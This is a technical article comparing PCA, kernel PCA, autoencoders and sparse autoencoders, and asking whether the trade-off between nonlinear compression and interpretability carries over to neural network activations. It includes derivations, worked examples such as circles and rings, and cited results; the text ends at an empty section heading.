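# Kernel PCA, Autoencoders and Neural Network Features: Does the Trade-off Between Nonlinear Compression and Interpretability Carry Over?

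## Linear and nonlinear encodings, and what it means to interpret them

An encoding replaces a list of measurements with another list, the code, that is easier to store, plot or reason about. In a linear encoding, each entry of the code is a weighted sum of the original measurements. A nonlinear encoding can use any function of them, so it can follow a curve in the data that a linear encoding would approximate with a straight line. The code can then often be shorter for the same accuracy, but its entries are usually harder to relate to the measurements. This trade-off is familiar from methods such as kernel PCA, which applies a linear method to a nonlinear transformation of the data, and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which train neural networks to encode and decode the data.

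Researchers now also encode a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. They do this to understand the network, and saving space hardly matters. It is not obvious that the trade-off between nonlinear compression and interpretability holds here. The most popular method, the sparse autoencoder, produces a code longer than the activation vector it encodes, and it combines a nonlinear encoder with a linear decoder.

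### Principal component analysis and the circle

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard linear encoding. It starts from n data points x₁, …, xₙ, each a vector, and subtracts their average so that every coordinate has mean zero. It then computes the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

which holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. Covariance measures how strongly two coordinates are related along a straight line. An eigenvector of C is a direction u that C only stretches, so that Cu = λu. For a u of length one, the eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the data along u. PCA sorts the eigenvectors by eigenvalue and keeps the top k. The code for a point x consists of its k projections uⱼᵀx, and the reconstruction adds the kept directions back together in those amounts, Σ (uⱼᵀx)uⱼ. The average squared error is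 the sum of the eigenvalues left out, and no other set of k directions does better. *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) describes the whole operation as a change of basis: PCA turns the axes and then drops the least useful ones.

*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) gives an example where PCA works very well. Three cameras at arbitrary angles film a ball oscillating on a spring. Each frame yields six numbers, two per camera, but the ball only moves back and forth along one line. All six numbers are scaled copies of the ball's position along that line, so one principal component recovers it, apart from noise.

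If the ball moves on a circle instead, one component is no longer enough. Take points (cos θ, sin θ) spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1/2, and the covariance between them is 0 because cos θ sin θ averages to zero over a full turn. So C is half the identity matrix, both eigenvalues are 1/2, and one component keeps exactly half of the variance. If PCA keeps the horizontal direction, the reconstruction is (cos θ, 0), which flattens the circle onto its horizontal diameter and sends the top and bottom points to the center. The angle θ alone would locate every point without error. Shlens illustrates this with a rider on a ferris wheel, whose position depends only on the angle of the wheel, which PCA does not recover.

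The circle is a simple example of a submanifold (manifold for short), a smooth and possibly curved surface inside a space with more dimensions. Its intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, is one, while the space around it has two dimensions. PCA can reduce the number of coordinates without losing information only to the dimension of the flat space that a manifold spans, whereas a nonlinear encoding may be able to reduce it to the intrinsic dimension.

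The angle has drawbacks of its own. Moving a point slightly to the right changes its PCA code by the same amount everywhere on the circle. The same move changes the angle at a rate of −sin θ, so the angle falls at the top of the circle, rises at the bottom and does not change at the far left and right. No fixed weight therefore relates the angle to the horizontal coordinate. The angle also has to jump from 360° back to 0° somewhere, so neighbouring points on either side of the jump get very different codes. Still, most people would find "the angle of the wheel" a more meaningful description than "the horizontal position". "Interpretable" can therefore mean easy to trace or easy to understand, and the angle is harder to trace but arguably easier to understand.

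### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers called its activation. In large language models this vector typically has thousands of entries, one per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives examples such as whether a text is a question, has positive sentiment or is about dogs.

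*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that looking for features one neuron at a time failed because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers then tried PCA and similar methods on the activations, but these are no longer the main tools for language models. Two hypotheses about how networks store features explain why.

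The linear representation hypothesis says that an activation h is a sum of feature directions,

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_Ma_M,

where each direction aᵢ belongs to one feature, zᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present, and only a few of the zᵢ differ from zero on any given input. Sharkey and colleagues separate a weak version, in which some concepts work like this, from a strong version, in which all do. They cite the success of several linear methods in support of the weak one and report counterexamples to the strong one in some models.

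The superposition hypothesis adds that M, the number of features, is larger than the number of dimensions. PCA returns at most one direction per dimension, so under superposition it cannot give every feature its own direction.

A nonlinear readout can recover more features than there are dimensions, with little error, when the features are rarely present together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. If only the first is present, h is 1; if only the second is, h is −1; if neither is, h is 0. The positive part of h gives the first feature, and the positive part of −h gives the second. This fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p² if each is present independently with probability p. At p = 0.01,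 this readout explains about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are.

So the network can store features linearly even when no linear method can read them back accurately. This encoding also depends on sparsity, because as p grows, collisions become common and it loses its advantage over storing just one of the features.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes

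Features in superposition call for a method with more directions than dimensions, and for a rule that picks a few of them for each input. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) has both. An autoencoder is a pair of functions, an encoder and a decoder, trained so that decoding the code returns the input. In an SAE the input is an activation h, and the two functions are

z = σ(Uh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c.

The encoder multiplies h by a matrix U, adds an offset b and applies a simple nonlinear function σ. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a latent. The decoder multiplies z by a matrix D and adds an offset c. Each column of D is an atom, a direction that enters the reconstruction in proportion to its latent. Training minimises

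‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the latents, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for this sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied this method early on to small models such as Pythia-70M. The penalty also shrinks latents that ought to be large, so later variants penalise the number of active latents instead of their size, or keep only the k largest, as TopK does.

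As an example of current sizes, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba. They set a target of 80 or 160 active latents at a time, which is roughly 0.1% to 1% of the total.

Both hypotheses are built into this design. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) explains that the linear decoder corresponds to the linear representation hypothesis, and having more latents than dimensions corresponds to the superposition hypothesis. An SAE will produce atoms and a reconstruction whether or not the hypotheses hold for the network, so a reasonable reconstruction is weak evidence for them.

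Researchers use SAEs to look for features that nobody has named in advance. To train a probe, they instead choose a property, label a set of inputs with it, and train a small classifier or regressor to predict it from the activations. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Garg and colleagues use the idea of a linear probe to split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that the network encodes features as directions that sum to the activation. The second, linear accessibility, is that a linear probe can recover each feature's value to within a small error.

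The two claims require very different layer widths. If at most k features are active at once, a width proportional to k times a logarithmic factor is enough for a nonlinear readout, but for linear probes the width has to grow almost as k². A poor linear probe therefore does not show that a feature is missing. In the example of two features in one dimension, the best linear probe explains half the variance of features that are almost perfectly recoverable.

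### Compression and sparse expansion

Kernel PCA and VAEs usually compress: they turn many coordinates into a few, and every input uses all of those few. SAEs expand an activation into many latents and limit how many are active. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defines dictionary size as the number of directions available and description length as the largest number needed for any one input. Compression reduces both. An SAE uses a larger dictionary so that each description can stay short, much as a language with a large vocabulary needs fewer words per sentence.

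| Method | Encoder | Decoder | Usual code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | linear | linear | fewer coordinates than the data, all in use |
| Kernel PCA | nonlinear | none built in; requires a search for a matching data point (a pre-image) | fewer coordinates than the data, all in use |
| VAE | nonlinear | nonlinear | fewer coordinates than the data, all available for every input |
| SAE | nonlinear | linear | many more latents than dimensions, few active |

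"Linear" in the table allows for a constant offset. An SAE's decoder is linear, since doubling a latent doubles its atom's contribution, but its encoder has a cut-off at zero, which can remove the small overlaps between features that a linear readout would pick up. People often call the whole SAE a linear method, which causes confusion. A claim that "linear methods suffice" for neural networks could be about how the network stores features, the SAE's decoder or a probe, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

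### Four tests of interpretability

An SAE might recover features that the network uses, or it might impose a coordinate system that merely makes the activations easier to describe. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), classical theory settles the matter when the codes are exactly sparse and their patterns of activity are well spread, because then only one dictionary fits. Those conditions are hard to check in a trained network, where the true features are unknown. In practice researchers look at properties of the latents, and at least four different ones go by the name of interpretability:

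1. Traceability: a person can trace the latent to the original coordinates and state how each contributes.
2. Describability: the latent has a meaning that fits into words, and the words predict when it is active.
3. Recurrence: the latent turns up again after training with a different random start or on different data.
4. Causal effect: changing the latent changes the output in the way its meaning predicts.

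PCA passes the traceability test because every component is a list of weights on the original coordinates. These weights are already most of an explanation when the coordinates are quantities like temperature and pressure, but they explain much less when the coordinates are neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each correspond to one neuron, a 45-degree rotation makes both neurons respond to both features without losing any information. The other three tests therefore matter more for activations.

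A latent can be easy to describe by chance. The usual way to describe one is to collect the inputs on which it is most active and look for what they share. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with sentences and the language model BERT. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for BERT's own coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. The low rate for random sentences suggests that the annotators were not just imagining patterns. Because even a random direction tends to pick out similar sentences, a good description is weak evidence that the network uses the direction.

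Automated scoring, in which a language model predicts a latent's activity from its description, has a similar problem. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of an SAE at their random starting values, or kept its atoms close to those values, and trained the rest. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Recurrence across training runs is harder to fake, and the results are mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B and differing only in random seed, shared only 30% of their latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 smaller SAEs on the older model GPT-2 and got a more favourable result. It counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had an atom with a cosine similarity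 of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none. The models and SAE sizes differ between the two papers, so neither figure is a general rate.

The latents that did not recur still spanned, as a group, much the same subspace in every run, so they were not pure noise. A subspace may recur even when no single direction in it does. In the circle example, the two eigenvalues are equal, so the first direction PCA finds in a finite sample depends on chance, but the plane is the same each time.

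When the training data changes, SAEs reproduce their features much better than PCA does. Peng and colleagues trained both on five collections of text, using two models that turn text into vectors. Pairs of SAEs shared 26–59% of their features, while the overlap for PCA was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

The causal test is whether the network uses the latent at all. A successful probe does not show this, since many properties are linearly readable even in randomly initialised networks. The usual approach is steering, which means changing the activations while the network runs to change its output. He et al. looked for latents that were active while a Qwen3 model was refusing a harmful request. If such a latent stands for refusal, strengthening it should make the model refuse harmless requests too. The selected latents did steer the models towards refusing, although the score was crude because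 it counted any answer with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal.

Causal tests also differ in how much they can detect, and passing one is stronger evidence when random directions fail it. In one benchmark of causal editing that Shi and colleagues discuss, the partly frozen SAEs did as well as the trained ones, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. In another test, which edits a few latents to change the name GPT-2 uses to complete a sentence, SAEs with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse.

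## Kernel PCA and the difficulty of reading its components

PCA fails on the circle because it can only rotate the axes and drop some of them. Kernel PCA runs the same procedure on a longer list of quantities computed from the original coordinates, such as their squares and products. A component that is linear in those quantities is a nonlinear function of the original coordinates, so it can follow a curve. *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, 1998) introduced the method and showed how to run it without computing the longer list.

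### The derivation

Let Φ be the map from a data point x to its list of new quantities, and call the space of such lists kernel space. With two variables, the map to all products of degree two is

Φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²).

The inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(y) is x₁²y₁² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₂²y₂², which equals (x·y)². We can therefore compute the inner product in kernel space by squaring the ordinary inner product. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that equals Φ(x)·Φ(y) for some map Φ, and using k in place of the inner products is called the kernel trick. The trick saves little computation with two variables, but a 16 × 16 pixel image has about 10 billion different products of five pixels, and the kernel (x·y)⁵ covers all of them with almost no extra computation.

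The trick works for PCA because PCA needs only inner products. Suppose for now that the images Φ(x₁), …, Φ(xₙ) of the training points average to zero. The covariance matrix in kernel space is C = (1/n) Σ Φ(xᵢ)Φ(xᵢ)ᵀ, and PCA looks for directions v with Cv = λv. Written out, this is

λv = (1/n) Σ (Φ(xᵢ)·v) Φ(xᵢ).

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the images of the training points. So v must be one too, whenever λ is not zero:

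v = α₁Φ(x₁) + … + αₙΦ(xₙ).

The search for a direction among billions of dimensions has become a search for n numbers. To find them, put this v into the eigenvalue equation and take the inner product of both sides with each Φ(xⱼ). The result is nλKα = K²α, where K is the kernel matrix, the n × n table of values k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The solutions that matter all satisfy the simpler equation

Kα = nλα,

so kernel PCA comes down to finding the eigenvectors of K.

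In practice the images do not average to zero, and subtracting their mean directly would require computing them. We can get the same effect by centring the kernel matrix, which means subtracting the row mean and column mean from each entry, then adding the mean of the whole matrix. The eigenvectors α also need rescaling so that v has length one in kernel space. The squared length of v is αᵀKα, which equals nλ times the squared length of α, so α must have squared length 1/(nλ).

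The code for a new point x is its projection onto each v that PCA keeps:

v·Φ(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x),

with the kernel values centred in the same way as before. Encoding a point thus means comparing it with every training point and adding up the results with the weights α.

### Kernels and cost

The polynomial kernel is (x·y + c)ᵈ. With c = 0, its kernel space contains the products of exactly d variables, and a positive c adds products of fewer variables. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). It equals 1 when x and y coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. Takeuchi, Akaho and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Multi-Line Analysis Combined Kernel PCA and Kernel SHAP*, warn that a very wide kernel brings the method back to linear PCA and a very narrow one makes it sensitive to noise. The wide kernel does this because it is roughly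 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2σ², which centring turns into an ordinary inner product divided by σ². With a very narrow kernel, each point resembles only itself, so the kernel matrix is close to the identity and no direction has noticeably more variance than any other.

Linear PCA has at most as many components as there are variables, whereas kernel PCA can have about as many as there are training points. Schölkopf and colleagues used this on the USPS database, a collection of 16 × 16 scans of handwritten digits from American mail. They computed components from 3,000 digits and trained a linear classifier on those components. With 32 components, linear PCA gave an error rate of 9.6%, and the best polynomial kernel gave 8.1%. With 256 components, the figures were 8.7% and 5.2%. Kernel PCA kept more useful information per coordinate here, but it reached its lowest error, 4.0%, by expanding the data to 2,048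 components with a degree-five kernel, eight times the number of pixels in an image.

The time and memory that kernel PCA needs depend mainly on the number of training points, n. The kernel matrix for 60,000 images has 3.6 billion entries, and the time to find all its eigenvectors grows as the cube of n. Random Fourier features, which are random wave-like functions of the input, avoid the matrix for kernels that depend only on the difference x − y, such as the Gaussian. A few thousand of these functions turn each point into a list of numbers. The inner products of these lists approximate the kernel, so ordinary PCA on the lists approximates kernel PCA. N'konzi and Klus (2026), in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*, used 2,000 such features to process all 60,000 training images of MNIST, another collection of handwritten digits, on a laptop.

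### Two rings

A small example shows what the components can look like. Put equal numbers of points, evenly spread, on two rings of radius 1 and 2 around the origin. Linear PCA is no help, since both of its components have variance 1.25 and neither separates the rings. Now use the kernel (x·y)². For a point at radius r and angle θ, a rotation of kernel space turns Φ(x) into

(r²/√2) · (cos 2θ, sin 2θ, 1).

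These three coordinates are uncorrelated, so they are the components. The first two each have a variance of r⁴/4 averaged over the rings, or (1/4 + 16/4)/2 = 2.125. The third is 0.71 on the inner ring and 2.83 on the outer one, so its variance is 1.125.

The two leading components therefore encode twice the angle, and only the third separates the rings. A plot of the first two components, which retain 79% of the variance in kernel space, would again show two nested rings, with opposite points coinciding. Opposite points have the same code even with all three components, because replacing x by −x leaves every product of two coordinates unchanged.

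The order of the components also depends on details of the kernel unrelated to the data. With (x·y + 1)² in place of (x·y)², kernel space gains the coordinates √2·x₁ and √2·x₂, each with variance 2.5. These become the first two components, and the one that separates the rings drops to fifth. A Gaussian kernel can do much better. When N'konzi and Klus applied one to noisy rings of radius 1 and 0.3, a straight line through the plot of the first two components separated the rings. With two-dimensional data, one can look at the data and pick a kernel that works, but Schölkopf and colleagues called the choice of kernel for a given task an open problem.

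### Why the components are hard to read

A component has one weight per variable in linear PCA, but one weight per training point in kernel PCA. Takeuchi and colleagues studied the brightness of 13 molecular emission lines at 683 positions in the galaxy NGC 1068. A linear component of these data has 13 weights, one per molecular line, so an astronomer can see which lines dominate. A kernel component has 683 weights, one per position, and they show only which positions a new position must resemble to score high. Setting most of the weights to zero leaves fewer training points to examine, but the remaining weights still correspond to training points rather than variables.

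As with the angle on the single circle, no fixed list of weights on the variables could replace the α's. The third component of the rings changes at a rate of √2·x₁ as a point moves to the right, so moving right increases it on the right-hand side and decreases it on the left. Polynomial kernels are a partial exception because one can multiply the component out and read off the weight of each product, though this is easy with three products and impractical with 10 billion.

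High-variance components may also have no meaning. In another experiment, Schölkopf and colleagues applied kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel to three round clusters. The first two components separated the clusters. The next three split each cluster in half, and the three after that split each cluster again, at right angles to the first split. A round cluster has no natural halves, so these six components reflect the kernel more than the data.

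It is also hard to understand a component through examples, because a point in kernel space usually has no pre-image, meaning no data point that maps to it. We therefore usually can't move along a component and see how the corresponding data point changes. For the Gaussian kernel, we can think of Φ(x) as a bump centred on x. A reconstruction from a few components is a sum of many bumps, some with negative weights, and such a sum is hardly ever a single bump.

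In the two-ring example, all images lie on a cone, where the third coordinate equals the length of the vector formed by the first two. Reconstruction from the first two components replaces the third coordinate with its average, which moves every point off the cone, so none has an exact pre-image. The closest points on the cone correspond to radii of about 1.32 and 1.80, so the rings are much closer together in the best available pre-images than in the original data. Each of these points on the cone has two pre-images, on opposite sides of the origin.

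### Finding approximate pre-images

Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces* (1998), looked for the point p whose image lies closest to the reconstruction in kernel space. For a Gaussian kernel, the best p is a weighted average of the training points,

p = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = gᵢ exp(−‖p − xᵢ‖²/2σ²),

where the numbers gᵢ come from the code and the α's. The weights depend on p itself, so the algorithm starts from a guess, computes a new p from the formula and repeats until p stops changing. Some of the gᵢ are negative, so the denominator can come close to zero and throw the iteration off. The only cure is to restart from another guess, and even a run that converges may have found only a local optimum.

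Their results on the USPS digits were mixed. When they added noise to the images and tried to remove it, kernel PCA's output was closer to the clean originals than linear PCA's, by a factor of 1.6 for Gaussian noise and 1.2 for randomly flipped pixels. Kernel PCA needed 512 and 256 components respectively, compared with 32 for linear PCA. On clean digits, linear PCA reconstructed better once it had more than about ten components. Kernel PCA tended to turn one person's 3 into a more typical 3, which helps remove noise but makes the reconstruction less faithful. In a test with noisy points along the outline of a square, kernel PCA gave the cleanest outline but used four components. A nonlinear autoencoder and a curve-fitting method described the same outline with a single coordinate, though less accurately. So kernel PCA can follow a curved manifold without reducing it to its intrinsic dimension.

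Kwok and Tsang (2004), in *The Pre-Image Problem in Kernel Methods*, replaced the iteration with a calculation from distances. For a Gaussian kernel, the distance D between two images in feature space and the distance d between the original points satisfy D² = 2 − 2exp(−d²/2σ²). Their method measures the distances from the reconstruction to the images of its ten nearest neighbours, converts them into distances in the original space, and finds the point that fits these best by least squares. The conversion works for Gaussian kernels and for polynomial kernels of odd degree. It fails for even degrees, as in the two-ring example, because the kernel value doesn't determine the sign of the inner product. On the digits, this method removed noise better than the iteration, and it also worked with a polynomial kernel for which their version of the iteration never converged.

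Bakır, Weston and Schölkopf, in *Learning to Find Pre-Images* (2003), pointed out that the training data already provide known pre-images, because the pre-image of Φ(xᵢ) is xᵢ. They used these examples to fit a nonlinear regression from codes back to data points, which can decode new codes quickly. In a small test with 100 noisy digits, its mean squared error was 29.2, slightly better than the 31.6 of a direct search for the closest image. Linear PCA had a much lower error, 13.8, but its images looked the worst of the three. A lower mean squared error evidently doesn't guarantee better-looking images, so it is hard to rank these methods by a single number.

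N'konzi and Klus derived a decoder that needs neither a search nor a separate regression. It relies on the fact that kernel space is also a space of functions of x, in which the inner product of a function f with Φ(x) is f(x). Suppose that one of these functions simply returns the first coordinate of x. Its inner product with Φ(x) is then x₁, and the same goes for the other coordinates. Apply this to a component v, which is a weighted sum of centred images, and each image turns back into its training point. With x̄ as the mean of the data and z₁, …, z_q as the code, the decoder is

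x̂ = x̄ + z₁b₁ + … + z_q b_q, where bⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)

and αᵢⱼ is the weight of training point i in component j.

The derivation requires either that the kernel space contain the coordinate functions, as it does for polynomial kernels with a positive constant c, or that the data lie in a closed, bounded region on which the kernel's functions can approximate any continuous function, as they can for the Gaussian kernel. The kernel (x·y)² meets neither condition. Each of its functions takes the same value at x and −x, so on the two rings every bⱼ is zero and the decoder returns the centre for every code.

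For the linear kernel x·y, the decoder is the same as that of PCA. For any kernel, it is linear in the code apart from the constant x̄, and N'konzi and Klus prove that no other decoder of this form has a smaller squared error on the training data. Like a sparse autoencoder, kernel PCA therefore has a nonlinear encoder and a linear decoder, and the bⱼ correspond to the autoencoder's atoms. Each entry of bⱼ is easy to interpret because it is the slope of a straight-line fit of one variable against the component. In linear PCA, one direction describes both what makes a component large and what the component adds to the reconstruction. In kernel PCA these can differ, and bⱼ describes what the component adds to the reconstruction.

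A linear decoder also gives up the advantage in compression. With q components, all its reconstructions lie in a flat space of q dimensions, and PCA by definition finds the flat space with the smallest error on the training data. Kernel PCA with this decoder can therefore match linear PCA there but never beat it. The errors N'konzi and Klus measured on 1,000 clean test digits follow the same pattern:

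| Method | Mean squared error, 50 components | Mean squared error, 100 components |
|---|---|---|
| Linear PCA | 0.0053 | 0.00059 |
| Gaussian kernel PCA, closed-form linear decoder | 0.0055 | 0.0011 |
| Gaussian kernel PCA, learned nonlinear decoder | 0.0031 | 0.00066 |

The learned decoder comes from Bakır and colleagues. With 50 components, its error is about 40% lower than that of linear PCA, but with 100 it is slightly higher. On these data, the nonlinear encoding improved on linear PCA only for short codes and only with a nonlinear decoder.

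The closed-form decoder is better in other respects. It matched the learned one when the digits were noisy enough, and it kept working with linear and cosine kernels, where the learned decoder failed. On the two noisy rings, only the learned decoder put some points on the wrong ring. With 4,000 training digits, the closed-form decoder was 845 times faster.

### Relating components to variables

The slopes in bⱼ miss any variable whose effects cancel out across the data, as happens on the two rings. Derivatives taken at each point avoid this problem. Reverter, Vegas and Oller (2014), in *Kernel-PCA data integration with enhanced interpretability*, plot the data on the first two kernel components and attach an arrow to each point, showing which way the point would move if a chosen variable increased slightly. On artificial data with three groups of points and six variables, the arrows for the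 five informative variables pointed towards the groups where those variables were high, while the arrows for the sixth, which was noise, showed no common direction. However, the user has to decide in advance which variables to plot, which is manageable with six variables but impractical with thousands of genes.

KPCA-IG, short for kernel PCA interpretable gradient, ranks variables by the average length of their arrows. Briscik, Dillies and Déjean (2023), in *Improvement of variables interpretability in kernel PCA*, compute the arrow for every variable at every training point, using all the components they keep instead of two. For a Gaussian kernel the derivatives have a simple formula, so the calculation is linear algebra with no random element.

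The KPCA-IG ranking was tested on three gene-expression datasets from patients with known diagnoses. The test kept only the top-ranked genes, grouped the patients with a standard clustering algorithm and compared the groups with the diagnoses. On Carcinom, which has 174 patients and 9,182 genes, the top 10 genes from KPCA-IG gave an accuracy of 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.48 for three other methods. With 300 genes, all four methods scored 0.69 or 0.70. On Glioma, the smallest dataset, KPCA-IG with 10 genes reached 0.42, while a much simpler scoring method reached 0.50.

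Of the competing methods, KPCA-permute is the most similar to KPCA-IG. It shuffles one variable at a time and measures how much the kernel matrix changes. On the largest dataset, with 150 genes selected, the two methods were about equally accurate (0.60 for KPCA-permute and 0.58 for KPCA-IG), but KPCA-permute took almost five hours and KPCA-IG took 40 seconds. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that KPCA-IG is faster than that it is more accurate. It also measures whether the chosen genes help to find patient groups, which is not quite the same as whether they strongly influence the components.

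Briscik and colleagues also ranked 54,613 gene measurements from 257 cancerous and non-cancerous liver samples. The top 25 included CDK1 and TTC36, which earlier studies had linked to liver cancer, and many others that had been linked to some form of cancer. This is encouraging, but it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is without knowing how often randomly chosen genes have such links in the literature. They did use a random baseline in another check, where kernel PCA separated the samples into clearer clusters with the top-ranked genes than with randomly ordered ones.

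KPCA-IG partly restores traceability but does not address the other three tests of interpretability, which are describability, recurrence and causal effect. It shows which variables matter for the code as a whole but not how each one contributes, because averaging the lengths of the arrows discards their directions. The score also does not separate one component from another. On the two rings, x₁ and x₂ get equal scores whichever components one keeps, so the ranking does not reveal the rings or angles.

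Other methods recover different parts of the link between kernel components and the original variables. Takeuchi and colleagues used Kernel SHAP, which divides a component's value at one position among the 13 molecular lines according to how much each line changes that value when added to various combinations of the others. They report physical meaning for the first four components, whereas earlier studies of the same galaxy with linear PCA had found it mainly in the first two. When kernel components serve as inputs to a neural network, the explanation needs two stages. *Supervised Multiple Kernel Learning approaches for multi-omics data integration* (2024) first ranks the components by their influence on the network's prediction, then uses KPCA-IG to relate the important components to genes.

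*Interpretable Feature Interaction via Statistical Self-supervised Learning on Tabular Data* (Zhang and Xiong, 2025) comes closest to giving kernel PCA the readable weights of linear PCA. Its method, Spofe, approximates each component by a polynomial in the original variables with only a few terms. To choose those terms while limiting the share of false discoveries, it uses synthetic variables that imitate the real ones but add no information about the component. On the two rings, two terms would be enough for the component that separates them, since that component is x₁² + x₂² up to scale and a constant. Unlike a ranking of the variables, the formula shows how they combine. But if no short polynomial approximates a component well, that component stays as hard to read as before.

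## Autoencoders, variational autoencoders and the meaning of their latents

Kernel PCA fixes its nonlinear map in advance through the choice of kernel, and it has no built-in way to map a code back to a data point. An autoencoder learns both an encoder and a decoder from the data, so we can change one latent, run the decoder and look at the result without searching for a pre-image. But that latent may not correspond to anything meaningful, even in a linear autoencoder.

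### Linear autoencoders and PCA

In a linear autoencoder, the encoder is a matrix A that turns a centred data point x into k latents, and the decoder is a matrix B that turns the latents back into a data point. Training minimises the average of ‖x − BAx‖². All reconstructions lie in a flat space of at most k dimensions, and PCA finds the one that minimises this error. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) proves that the error has a single minimum, so training cannot get stuck in a worse local one. At this minimum, BA projects the data onto the space spanned by the top k principal directions.

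Minimizing the reconstruction error determines the product BA but not A and B separately. Suppose PCA gives a point the code (p, q). An autoencoder could use the latents p + q and p − q instead, since its decoder can recover p as half their sum and q as half their difference. More generally, GA and BG⁻¹ reconstruct the data exactly as well as A and B for any invertible matrix G. The autoencoder finds the same subspace as PCA, but each latent can be any linear combination of the principal components.

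Extra penalties can remove this freedom. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) proves that, with a penalty on the squared weights, a standard matrix decomposition of the decoder recovers the principal directions, although the latents may still be rotated. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) also removes the rotation by penalising each latent with a different strength.

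### What nonlinear layers change

A decoder with nonlinear layers can produce reconstructions that lie on a curved surface. For points on a circle, a decoder that computes (cos θ, sin θ) needs only one latent, while PCA needs two components.

The encoder is harder to get right. Chen and Fuge (2024), in *Compressing Latent Space via Least Volume*, prove that if a continuous autoencoder reconstructs its data perfectly, the set of codes is a copy of the data that may be stretched and bent but not torn or glued together. A circle has no such copy on a line. Any continuous encoder with one latent gives some pair of opposite points the same code, so the decoder must be off by at least the radius on one of them. In practice, a network can confine the large errors to a short arc where the latent changes steeply, like the jump from 360° to 0°. A sphere has the same problem, since it is intrinsically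 two-dimensional but a perfect continuous code for it needs three latents.

Using a curved surface also loses some convenient properties of PCA. The guarantee about local minima no longer holds, so the result can depend on the random starting weights. The latents also have no natural order. PCA sorts its components by variance, but an autoencoder can shrink an important latent and magnify it again in the decoder. Chen and Fuge restore an order by limiting how much the decoder can magnify and penalising the product of the latents' standard deviations. In the linear case, their method gives exactly PCA.

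Third, a nonlinear autoencoder has many more equivalent codes than a linear one, which can only mix its latents in fixed proportions. The nonlinear autoencoder can use any continuous, invertible recoding. For example, it could replace (p, q) with (p, q + sin p) and have the decoder subtract sin p.

### The variational autoencoder

A VAE, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, adds noise to the code and a penalty on its distribution. For each input x, the encoder outputs two numbers per latent, a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. The decoder receives a random sample

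zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ,

where each εⱼ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Because the randomness is all in ε, training can still work out how a small change in μⱼ or σⱼ would affect the result. One draw per training example is enough in practice, as Venkatasubramanian and Barajas-Solano (2024), in *Variational Encoder-Decoders for Learning Latent Representations of Physical Systems*, note for a closely related method.

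The loss for one input has two terms:

½‖x − Dec(z)‖², averaged over ε, + β · ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior in which the latents are independent standard normal variables. If β equals the noise variance in the decoder's model of the data, minimising the loss also raises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data under the model. In the variant called β-VAE, β can be chosen freely.

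The penalty is easiest to understand from two cases. A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input has the same distribution as the prior and contains no information about x. Its penalty is ½(0 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 0. A latent with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 costs

½(1 + 0.01 − 1 − log 0.01) ≈ 2.31 nats,

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Almost all of this comes from the logarithm, which charges for precision: every further tenfold reduction in σ costs another 2.3 nats or so. Without this charge, the encoder could shrink σ towards zero and the VAE would turn back into an ordinary autoencoder.

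### Switched-off latents and intrinsic dimension

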